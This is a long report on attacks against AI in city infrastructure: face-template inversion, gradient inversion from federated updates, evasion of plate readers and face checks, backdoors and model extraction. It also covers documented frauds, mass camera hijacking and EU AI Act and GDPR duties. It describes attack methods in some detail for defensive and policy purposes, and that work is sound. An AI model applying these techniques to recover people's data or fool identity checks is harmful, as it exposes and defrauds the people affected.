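| Recogniser that made the template | Earlier attack, MAP2V | Han and colleagues, average | Lowest and highest of the four |
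|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50, ordinary | 77.9% | 83.7% | 65.7% and 99.2% |
| IR152, ordinary | 73.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% and 95.0% |
| DCTDP, privacy-preserving | 78.3% | 84.4% | 68.4% and 98.5% |
| PartialFace, privacy-preserving | 77.2% | 83.9% | 68.0% and 99.5% |
| HFCF, privacy-preserving | 28.0% | 83.1% | 66.5% and 98.3% |
| MinusFace, privacy-preserving | 20.2% | 67.6% | 44.5% and 96.5% |

Privacy-preserving face recognisers disguise the photograph before the model receives it, but most leave the template unprotected. HFCF and MinusFace looked fairly safe until a better attack appeared. Defences against evasion have followed the same pattern.

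A threshold that accepts 1% of strangers is lenient for a city. A camera comparing one passer-by with a watch list of 10,000 people would produce about 100 false matches, so an operator would choose a much stricter setting. Fewer reconstructed faces would then pass, though a human might still recognise the rest.

Until recently the attacker also had to know which recogniser had made the template. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained five converters, one for each of the main ways recognisers arrange their templates. A classifier estimates which kind a stolen template is and blends the five results accordingly. They report that faces reconstructed from the templates of seven recognisers not used in training passed as the right person 40% more often on average than those made with earlier methods.

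### Cameras that send features instead of video

Some cameras run the first part of a neural network and send the resulting features to a server, which saves bandwidth and avoids sending pictures of the street. A face template is a feature list of this kind, so the template results suggest that images might also be reconstructed from the features these cameras send.

Someone who intercepts the features can invert them with the help of a second camera of the same make. If F(x) is what the camera sends for picture x, the attacker shows it many pictures of their own and trains a decoder R that

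makes the average of ‖R(F(x)) − x‖² as small as possible

The decoder then turns intercepted features into pictures. Posit (2020), a data-science software company, published a worked demonstration of this attack, which requires repeated queries to the model but almost no knowledge of how it works internally. The demonstration used images of single letters from the world's alphabets, which are far simpler than images of a street.

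How much a decoder can recover depends on where the camera splits the network. Features from the first layers keep most of the picture's detail, while later layers discard detail that isn't needed for the task. Splitting later gives more privacy but requires a more powerful camera.

Features aren't anonymous just because an attacker can't reconstruct a picture from them. A city that follows pedestrians from one camera to the next uses features that distinguish people, and anyone who intercepts those features can match people the same way. If the city only needs to know how many people crossed a square, the camera can send just the count, from which an attacker can reconstruct almost nothing.

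### Recovering data from shared updates

Federated learning keeps data on phones or meters, but the updates they send can contain it. The simplest case is a linear layer with one output:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with a. Raising the weight w₁ slightly changes a by x₁ times as much, while raising the bias b changes a by exactly the same amount. So

gradient for w₁ = g × x₁, and gradient for b = g

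Dividing the first weight's gradient by the bias gradient gives the first input, x₁. Suppose a smart meter trains on three readings, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and sends the server weight gradients of −0.12, −0.90 and −0.24 and a bias gradient of −0.6. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the exact readings. The peak of 1.5 might come from someone cooking dinner.

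A larger batch mixes the records. If the meter averages its gradients over that day and another with readings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 and a g of −0.2, the division gives 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5. These values are a weighted average, with three parts of the first day to one part of the second, and match neither day. With 100 days in the batch, a single ratio reveals little about any of them. But real layers have many outputs, each with a different mixture, and an attacker can still recover a record from an output that responds to no other record in the batch.

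For deeper networks the attacker usually searches instead. They invent an input and a label, compute the gradient these would produce, and adjust both until

‖gradient from the invented data − gradient the device sent‖

is as small as possible. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, and it works best on small pictures and small batches.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, adapted it to models that predict where a person will go next. Their attacker starts each search from the place found in the previous round, since people don't move far in ten minutes. From the second round on, the language model GPT-3.5 suggests five likely next places, and the attacker picks the one nearest to the search result. The attacker then discards outliers and averages the most similar reconstructions. The table shows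 the average distance between the reconstructed and true locations for 100 randomly chosen users in each dataset.

| Training round | 2019 method, New York buses | Zheng and colleagues, New York buses | Zheng and colleagues, check-ins on the social network Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 m | 17 m | 22 m |
| 10 | 193 m | 61 m | 94 m |
| 20 | 684 m | 203 m | 224 m |
| 30 | 1,094 m | 537 m | 664 m |
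| 50 | 3,070 m | 959 m | 1,247 m |

An error of 17 metres is small enough to identify a building, whereas an error of a kilometre identifies only a neighbourhood. The attack weakens as the model learns because the updates carry less information, so people who take part in the first rounds are the most exposed. Models that learned faster also leaked less than slower ones in the same round. The Gowalla column is a better guide to personal privacy than the bus data, because buses follow fixed routes and timetables.

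### Is a plausible reconstruction a real record?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that European regulators overrate these dangers. His main objection is that an attacker who reconstructs a convincing picture has no objective way to tell whether it was in the training data, because the attacker doesn't have the real data to compare it with. A membership test could help, but such tests make errors. Testing every possible record works only for tables with few possible values, since a record containing 64 bits of information has about 18 billion billion possibilities.

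Published accuracy scores can hide how many different training images an attack recovered. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a training set with five pictures. An attack that recovers all five can have the same average accuracy as one that recovers the same picture repeatedly.

The objection is strong against class inversion, which may produce a blend of someone's photographs or, as Ho and colleagues found, a picture of nobody in particular. But the attacker may not need a real training photograph. If a police watch list contains a name, any good likeness of that person is enough to expose or impersonate them. *DiffMI* (2025) therefore argues for judging reconstructions with recognisers not used in the attack, and counts a match as a true breach because people can't change their faces. Han and colleagues tested their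 portraits this way, which is better than the test Ho and colleagues criticise, but recognisers of similar design may still make the same mistakes. A line-up with human judges would be more convincing.

The objection is much weaker against templates and updates. A stolen template came from a real person's face, so it hardly matters whether that face was also in a training set. In the smart-meter example, the division returns the true readings, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. The objection partly applies to the journey attack, because the attacker doesn't know whether a given location is wrong by 20 metres or by a kilometre. Agreement between several rounds is evidence that a location is accurate, but it isn't proof.

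Domingo-Ferrer is right that gradient inversion requires access to the updates. A city that trains on one central server and releases only the finished model doesn't face this attack, but it then has to protect a central store of everyone's raw data.

### What the defences stop

Fredrikson and colleagues found in 2015 that rounding confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 was enough to make the reconstructed face unrecognisable, but they hadn't tested an attacker who adapted to the rounding. By 2022, attackers no longer needed scores. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022), Kahla, Chen and colleagues sample points around an image, note where the label changes, and move towards the middle of the region labelled as the target. They report results comparable to a white-box attack. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) instead uses shadow models to estimate the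 hidden scores. Both papers came before the recheck by Ho and colleagues, so their success may also be overstated. Hiding scores also doesn't protect a stolen template or an intercepted update.

Template protection changes the stored numbers using a different secret for each person. PolyProtect passes them through a personal polynomial, MLP-Hash passes them through a random neural network that outputs zeros and ones, and SlerpFace rotates them towards noise. If a protected template leaks, the operator can cancel it and issue another from the same face, which is impossible with an ordinary template. Han and colleagues tried their attack on all three methods and say it still works on protected templates, so a city shouldn't assume that protection makes a leak harmless. The secrets should at least be stored separately from the templates, so that one break-in doesn't expose both. Homomorphic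 encryption, which lets a server compare templates without decrypting them, takes much more computing.

Secure aggregation hides each device's update from the server. Suppose three meters want to send 5, 8 and 2. The first two agree on a secret number, 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts, and the last two do the same with 13. The server receives 45, −19 and −11, which reveal nothing individually but add up to the correct total of 15. To an attacker, the total resembles an update from one very large batch. The protection depends on how many devices are honest. If the server's operator controls 99 of 100 meters, they can subtract those 99 updates from the total and read the last one. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect the finished model from inversion.

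Added noise works against all four attacks but makes models less accurate. In the warfarin study, differential privacy stopped the gene attack when ε was 1 or less. But in simulated trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised patients' risk of death or other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times that of standard treatment. A demand forecast can tolerate more error than a drug dose, so a utility may find a workable value of ε where a hospital can't.

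For journeys, Zheng and colleagues compared standard noisy training with three methods designed for locations, including their own. On the New York data, the attacker's estimates under standard training were off by an average of 4,960 metres at ε = 1, but only 251 metres at ε = 50. The researchers write that their method resists the attack best in most cases, but their results table shows the opposite, with errors of 1,586 and 65 metres at the same settings. They also report that it keeps predictions more accurate than the others at the same level of risk, which could still make it useful. Before choosing it over standard noisy training, an agency would need to repeat the comparison on its own data and check the first rounds separately, because the updates reveal the most then.

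## Which city systems are most exposed, and have such attacks happened?

Face-verification systems that control access to public services are the most exposed, and criminals have already fooled them for money. The best evidence for attacks on plate readers and road signs comes from researchers' tests on streets and in car parks, while the best evidence for attacks on traffic lights and power grids comes from simulations.

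Each filled cell below gives the strongest evidence, the access an attacker needs, and the likely harm, in that order. "Simulation" means that researchers attacked simulated traffic or a simulated grid. "Laboratory" means that they attacked real models or data that they held themselves. "Street test" means that they tried the attack outdoors, and "real attack" means that someone used it on a working service for gain.

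| City system | Evasion | Backdoor | Model extraction | Membership inference | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition and face checks | Real attack: bought photographs and an altered phone; fraud in a victim's name | Laboratory: a chance to alter the app; an impostor gets in | Laboratory, on a 40-person model: 41,216 queries; faces rebuilt offline | | Laboratory: a stolen template and use of the recogniser; a recognisable portrait |
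| Plate readers | Street test: a pattern on the attacker's own car; a missed or wrong plate | | Laboratory, on a house-number reader: 15,000 queries or more; a model to practise on | | |
| Person detection in video | Street test: patterned clothing; a missed person | | Laboratory, in part: the device and days of measurement; a model to practise on | | |
| Cars that read road signs | Street test: a poster or stickers on a sign; a missed stop sign | Street test: some training pictures and a mark on the sign; a stop sign read as a speed limit | | | |
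| Traffic signals | Simulation: false vehicle reports; long queues | | Simulation: a view of the lights and one approach; better-aimed false reports | | |
| Traffic forecasts and navigation | Street test, on a live service: 99 phones; drivers sent elsewhere | | | | |
| Travel records | | | | Laboratory: published counts and earlier knowledge of the target; a sensitive fact about one person | Laboratory: the updates a phone sends; the places someone visits |
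| Electricity grid and meters | Simulation: control of many meters; a false picture of the grid | | | Laboratory: published totals; a household's presence in them | |
| Water network | | | | | |

An empty cell means no evidence was found, but the system may still be vulnerable. Researchers can only test systems they have access to, and few have access to a water company's detector. The row for water networks is empty because the case for evasion there rests on comparison with power grids. The stolen Flock camera doesn't count as extraction because nobody has reported recovering a working model from it.

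MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one entry, researchers found 54 Android apps in which a backdoor could be added to the model inside the app. Some of these apps were used for face authentication.

### Ranking by access and consequence

1. **Face checks that people complete on their own phones.** The attacker controls the camera, works from home and can try again after a failure. Success brings money or someone else's identity.
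2. **Plate readers and street cameras.** Any driver can change how their own car looks, but gets no sign of whether the change worked. A missed plate can let a wanted car through, and a misread one can send police after the wrong driver.
3. **Travel records and stored face templates.** The attacker needs published counts and some earlier knowledge, or a leaked file. The harm falls on one person at a time, but that person can't change their face or their past journeys.
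4. **Cars that read road signs.** Anyone can reach a sign, and a missed stop sign could kill. It ranks this low because only two of 30 combinations worked on commercial cars, and a driver is usually watching the road too.
5. **Traffic forecasts and signals.** An attacker needs a cartload of phones, or false radio reports in a city whose lights rely on them. The usual result is delay.
6. **Power and water.** The consequences could be the worst of all, but the attacker must first take control of many meters or a pumping station.

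Power and water systems come last because an intruder who controls a pump can simply switch it off, and deceiving the anomaly detector only helps to hide the damage. Ranking by worst outcome alone would put these systems first. That order is useful for deciding how well to guard a control room, but less useful for deciding which models to test against adversarial attacks.

The order of second and third place is debatable. A city that has few plate readers and regularly publishes detailed travel data should swap them.

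### The Shanghai tax fraud and other face-check cases

In the largest documented case, fraudsters passed the face check of Shanghai's tax service. They bought identity details and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos of the faces blinking and nodding. During the face check, an altered phone sent the tax system the video instead of the camera's picture. The fraudsters then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

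MITRE states that the fraudsters collected $77 million. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* instead reports that the invoices were worth 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). This is probably more accurate, because sellers of fake invoices normally earn only a fraction of the face value. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had run the scheme since 2018. Neither account gives a verdict.

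AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an "Adversarial Example". The attack was evasion in the broad sense, but the fraudsters did not compute a pattern to fool a model. The system correctly matched the face in their video to the victim but mistook the recording for a live person.

The ATLAS case from California is even further from the research literature. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims with the state. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences with other people's details, then wore the same wig in the selfie that the identity service ID.me asked for. The two pictures matched because both showed him, and the failure was in accepting the forged licence. He received at least $3.4 million, and in 2023 a court sentenced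 him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

Local government staff in Wenzhou, China, held up printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock them in on a facial recognition attendance system, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). Ordinary surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Similar frauds have hit private services in China, and public services may use the same kind of face check. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes a group that animated still photographs to break into accounts on major platforms. The group reportedly made 200,000 yuan before police arrested four people. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) reports that a student in Changsha used AI-made face videos to pass payment platforms' checks and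 help steal over 50,000 yuan. The student went to prison.

That makes three documented cases against public services. All three targeted face checks, and only the Wenzhou case took place in a local government's own offices. At the end of July 2026, ATLAS held 68 cases, 18 marked as incidents and 50 as exercises, mostly by researchers. Only the Shanghai and California incidents involve a public service's checks. Even the count of 18 overstates the number of known attacks, because one incident is a security researcher's discovery that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, whose face-search tool police use. The repository held keys to 70,000 video samples, and MITRE warns that an attacker with access to training data could have planted errors, but nobody is known to have done so. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023)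 similarly objects that academics carried out some of ATLAS's "real-world" attacks without malice, and that it's unclear who else would want to carry them out.

Attackers do extract models when the model itself is valuable. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send its Claude models 16 million queries and train their own models on the answers. That averages under 700 queries per account, so a daily limit of 1,000 queries per account might not have stopped them. No comparable campaign against a city's model is publicly known, and few city models would be worth the effort.

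### How many cameras fall to ordinary break-ins?

Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, one operator took over more than 14,530 surveillance cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, most of them in Ukraine and Russia. The security firm Hunt.io describes the campaign in *Operation CameraSwarm*. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) gives a breakdown by method.

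| Way in | Cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the password | 12,324 | 85% |
| Bypassing the login through a software flaw | 1,923 | 13% |
| Connecting through the maker's relay by serial number | 283 | 2% |

None of this involved deceiving a model. The list of passwords began with "admin" for both the user name and the password.

Comparing 14,530 cameras with three frauds exaggerates the gap, since all the cameras were part of one campaign and nobody has said how many belonged to cities. Counting campaigns is fairer, and by that measure ordinary break-ins are still much more common. A week before reporting this campaign, Hunt.io described another operator targeting 58 cameras. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, traced attempted attacks on cameras in 2026 to infrastructure that it attributes to Iran. ASIS International, an association of security professionals,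 describes a campaign by Russian military intelligence in which just a sample of the targets included more than 10,000 cameras. In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned of further break-ins to Dahua cameras. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, adds that government institutions and military units there use Chinese-made equipment.

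States have used hacked cameras to assess bomb damage and correct the aim of missiles in the Gulf, according to ASIS International. Fixes for some of the flaws involved have been available since 2017.

Attackers who want private data rarely need model inversion either. *A huge Chinese database of faces and vehicle license plates spilled online* (Dissent, 2022) relays a report that a technology company left a database open, probably through human error. The database held over 800 million records at its peak. Control systems were also vulnerable before they contained AI models. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) covers an insider's attack in 2000 on the sewerage controls of Maroochy Shire, Australia.

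### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Because there were thousands of papers but only a handful of crimes, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals use the field's methods at all. They argue that attackers choose whatever method takes the least money and effort, which is rarely calculating an adversarial example. For example, a driver who wants to avoid a plate reader can smear mud on the plate.

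"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports that a search of the AI Incident Database found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. The paper also examines a company's working detector of phishing pages, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, but the rest included the 100 evasive pages mentioned in NIST's taxonomy, whose makers had used tricks known for decades. MITRE adds that altered logos got past the model that compares brands, but other parts of the product still flagged the pages.

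A 2021 contest supports the same view. Teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

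Query attacks may also be weaker than reported. Studies have reported success rates above 95%, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested the attacks on live cloud services and found them less effective. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intruders, which is as hard for outsiders to query as a roadside camera.

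Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, concluding, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Cheaper attacks and missing records

Their economic argument depends on prices, which have fallen since 2023. AI assistants wrote all the code for the SPAR number-plate rim, and the attack cost under $100. Face fraud has become easier too. The Shanghai pair had to obtain customised phones and separate software. By 2024, criminals could buy ProKYC, a ready-made tool that produces forged documents and matching selfie videos. The student in Changsha also bought forgery tools online.

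One skilled person can also design an attack that thousands of others use. For example, people can wear a patterned shirt without doing any of the computation its designer may have done. An attacker can also search for effective changes without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best, much as Bill Swearingen's program does with its camouflage patterns. It is more useful for a city to ask whether an attacker can get a model to practise on, by any method.

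AI assistants make sophisticated attacks easier, but they also make password guessing and forgery easier, so attackers won't necessarily switch methods. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that attackers have so far mostly used simpler methods, but that record is a poor guide to future attacks on systems such as plate readers, where a printed adversarial pattern might soon cost little more than a false plate.

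The record is also incomplete. When a camera fails to detect a car, it leaves no entry to investigate, and a copied model keeps working normally. Researchers found the phishing pages only because a company opened its logs to them. Ordinary break-ins also go unrecorded. Hunt.io found the Dahua operator's files because the operator had accidentally published them online. The missing records are a reason to doubt both totals, but they don't show that attacks on models are as common as ordinary break-ins.

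A city could look for evasion by comparing random photographs with the logged plate readings. If one car in 1,000 carried a pattern that made the software misread its plate, staff who checked 1,000 photographs a month would see at least one such car in about 63% of months. They would still miss cars that never triggered the camera, so they would need a separate count to find those, such as one from a sensor under the road.

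## What do law and security standards require of cities and their suppliers?

The EU AI Act is the law that deals most directly with attacks on models. It entered into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of those systems, but it won't apply to most high-risk city systems until December 2027.

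### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires suppliers to make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who try to change the systems' outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", suppliers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion and "confidentiality attacks".

Article 15 names evasion, and the two kinds of poisoning it lists cover most backdoors. It doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but the term naturally includes model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. The general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits a dishonest employee of the company that trained the model less well than an outsider who places an adversarial sticker.

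Suppliers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 does not require them to state its accuracy under attack. A supplier could truthfully report 95% accuracy for an image classifier that scores 95% on clean pictures and 0% under attack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between natural and adversarial causes of error, and find shortcomings in the provisions. The duties to withstand faults and attacks can conflict. In tests with artificial fog, adversarially trained models did much worse than an ordinary one, so a supplier who hardens a camera against attacks may make it less reliable in bad weather.

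### Which city systems count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act is a closed list of high-risk uses. It includes remote biometric identification and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Most of the table below comes from examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| City system | High-risk? | Reason |
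|---|---|---|
| Software that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | A failure could cause collisions or hold up ambulances |
| Traffic analytics that only inform staff | No | It doesn't change the lights |
| Pressure monitoring in drinking-water pipes | Yes | It protects the supply |
| Electricity demand forecasts | No | Separate systems handle safety |
| Anomaly detection in grid data | Depends on its use | Yes if it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns, no if staff only use it to improve operations |
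| Face recognition of people at a distance | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Face checks that confirm a claimed identity | No, as a rule | Annex III exempts one-to-one verification |
| Plate readers | Usually not | Annex III doesn't list them, though police profiling of individuals is listed |
| Cars that read road signs | Not directly under Article 15 | Vehicle-safety law is to adopt similar requirements |

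Face checks, the systems that criminals are known to have fooled for money, mostly fall outside Article 15. Plate readers, the subject of the most realistic street tests, usually do too.

The EU AI Act classifies infrastructure systems as high-risk only if a national government has designated their operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. Two cities could therefore buy the same traffic-light controller, and only one would have a right to Article 15 protection. The European Commission notes that a buyer can demand compliance in its tender without revealing whether it is a critical entity.

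The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May 2026, state that they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, but any component whose failure endangers health or safety does.

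How the new wording applies to traffic lights is debatable. The controller in the Cologne simulation could choose only combinations of green lights that don't conflict, so false reports caused delays but didn't give crossing traffic a green light at the same time. A supplier could argue that such a controller is an efficiency tool. The Commission's point about blocked ambulances is a good counterargument, because a long enough queue is itself dangerous.

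### Who must comply, and by when?

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 15 is mainly the provider's responsibility. A city is normally a deployer, but it takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Retraining a traffic model on pictures of its own junctions could count as substantial modification, so a city should get legal advice first.

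The 2026 amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

The exemption applies to a whole product type, so a supplier that lawfully sold one camera before the start date can go on selling identical ones. A city could buy a camera in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15. The 2030 deadline doesn't apply to private water companies, so their older systems might never have to comply if they stay unchanged. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a model harder to attack.

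### When does a model count as personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and an inference attack can serve as a legal test of whether a model contains personal data. If it does, the organisation using the model needs a legal basis for doing so. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover the model itself but still covers any personal data people feed into it.

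The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained how to tell the difference in December 2024. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
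- that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider every means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The law firm William Fry reads this as including membership inference and model inversion. Inversion is easy to include, and the case for including membership inference is strongest where a person's presence in the training data is itself sensitive, as with users of a hospital shuttle.

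The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the choice of measure could decide a case. The likelihood-ratio attack can look weak by average accuracy and still identify some members of the training set with very few false alarms, so authorities should ask for results at low false-positive rates. Against a small model, the attack also takes little enough computation to count as a means that someone might reasonably use.

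National authorities decide case by case, using the developer's documents, which can include evidence that the model resists current attacks. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that the authorities may reach different conclusions. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind cities directly, but the EDPB can overrule an authority that departs from it. Police work falls under a separate directive, so the opinion offers only indirect guidance on police plate readers.

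A city that uses someone else's model has its own duty to check that the developer lawfully obtained and used any personal data the model contains. Authorities should ask whether the city made this check, and the EDPB expects it to be more detailed where the use is riskier.

A later ruling may narrow the test. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. That depends on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying people. The case wasn't about AI, but by the same reasoning a model might be personal data for a supplier that keeps the training records and anonymous for a city that can't link its outputs to anyone.

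### How do the voluntary standards compare?

The European standards body ETSI has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which was developed from a 2025 specification. Developers and operators who follow it must analyse threats to their systems, and the standard recommends covering data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Developers must also test a model's security before release, preferably with independent testers.

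In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure staff can still run the plant if the AI fails. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This would limit what an intruder could do with a compromised model, but it wouldn't stop false sensor readings from misleading the model.

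| Document | Binding? | How specific is it about the five attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Names evasion and poisoning, and groups the rest as confidentiality attacks |
| EDPB opinion | It interprets a binding law | Covers the extraction of personal data, with no numerical limit |
| ETSI standard | Only if a contract or law requires it | Names poisoning, inversion and membership inference, with no pass mark |
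| NIST taxonomy | No | Describes all five in detail, but sets no requirements |
| Joint advice on operational technology | No | Says little about individual attacks and more about system design and fallback |

A city can make the voluntary documents binding by writing them into a contract. It could use NIST's taxonomy to name the attacks, ETSI's standard to set the supplier's security process, and the agencies' advice to design the fallback.

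### One traffic camera, three organisations

If a city that is a designated critical entity buys a camera system that counts vehicles and adjusts the lights at a junction, the company that sells the system under its own name is the provider, even if a subcontractor trained the counting model. The city is the deployer. The European Commission would assess the counting and the control of the lights as one system, so the company can't avoid the rules by arguing that the model only counts vehicles.

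| Matter | What the AI Act requires | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | The company assesses its own product | Results under named attacks, from an independent tester |
| Origin of the model | A written agreement between company and subcontractor | A list of all training data and downloaded models |
| Logs | Automatic records, which the city keeps for at least six months | A random sample of pictures, with a deletion date |
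| Updates | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Notice, repeated tests and a way back to the old version |
| Manual fallback | Robustness measures, which "may include" a backup | A tested timetable and a rule for switching to it |
| Incidents | The city tells the company, which reports serious incidents to the authorities | Reports of lesser attacks, break-ins and stolen cameras |

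Under Annex III, outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems, so this camera doesn't need an independent test before the city buys it. The city can arrange its own trial. If an attack fails on all 300 test vehicles, the city can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time under those conditions, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The result doesn't apply to other attacks, and the tester should know how the camera's defences work, as in any adaptive attack.

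The written agreement must give the company the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Breaches of this duty are punishable by fines. The duty doesn't apply to people who publish free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. If the subcontractor started from a free image network with a backdoor in it, the network's publisher would have no such duty to the company, but the company would still be responsible for the finished camera.

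The city can use a hash, a digital fingerprint of the model file, to check that the installed model is the one the company tested. A matching hash doesn't rule out backdoors, so the contract should also require the subcontractor to keep the training data for later checks.

The random sample of pictures helps the city find errors that the logs don't show, but it is also a new store of personal data, so it needs a deletion date.

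The city needs a rule for when to switch to the fallback, because the fallback can be worse than the attack, as the fixed timetable was in the Cologne simulation. The city should switch when it can no longer trust the lights to be safe or when queues exceed a set length, not at every alarm.

Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious injuries and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, or two days for such a disruption. A fake queue that delays drivers for an hour would probably not qualify. Since September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has also required makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. It is unclear whether fooling a model with a printed pattern counts as exploiting a vulnerability, so the contract should require a report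 either way.

### Should the law demand robustness that nobody can yet certify?

The best argument for detailed duties is that the market rewards less robust products. A city can measure a camera's ordinary accuracy in a week of trials, but few can measure how well it resists attacks. Because adversarial training usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, a supplier who invests in robustness may look worse in a tender. Also, only the supplier and its subcontractor can examine the training data.

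No accepted test shows whether a system complies with the EU AI Act. Suppliers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that they meet the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard published so far concerns quality management. Suppliers must therefore decide for themselves what "appropriate" robustness means, and may learn years later that a regulator disagrees.

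Checklists don't ensure that suppliers test robustness thoroughly. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no question on whether the supplier has completed and recorded robustness tests. A supplier could answer yes after trying one weak attack.

The 2026 amendments also confirm that a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This saves duplicate paperwork, but it will protect against evasion or backdoors only if the manufacturer has tested for them.

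The objection is convincing against a fixed pass mark, because later attacks have broken dozens of published defences and suppliers would tune their models to whatever test the law specified. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose. A supplier can already state which attacks it tried, what attack budget it allowed and how often the attacks succeeded, and a buyer can compare two such statements without an official standard. Comparison will be easiest for cameras, because image models have public test suites.

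Detailed robustness duties could also draw money away from basic security. In the 2026 Dahua campaign, attackers took over most of the compromised cameras by guessing passwords. A city that can enforce only one security clause should use it to require unique passwords and quick software fixes.
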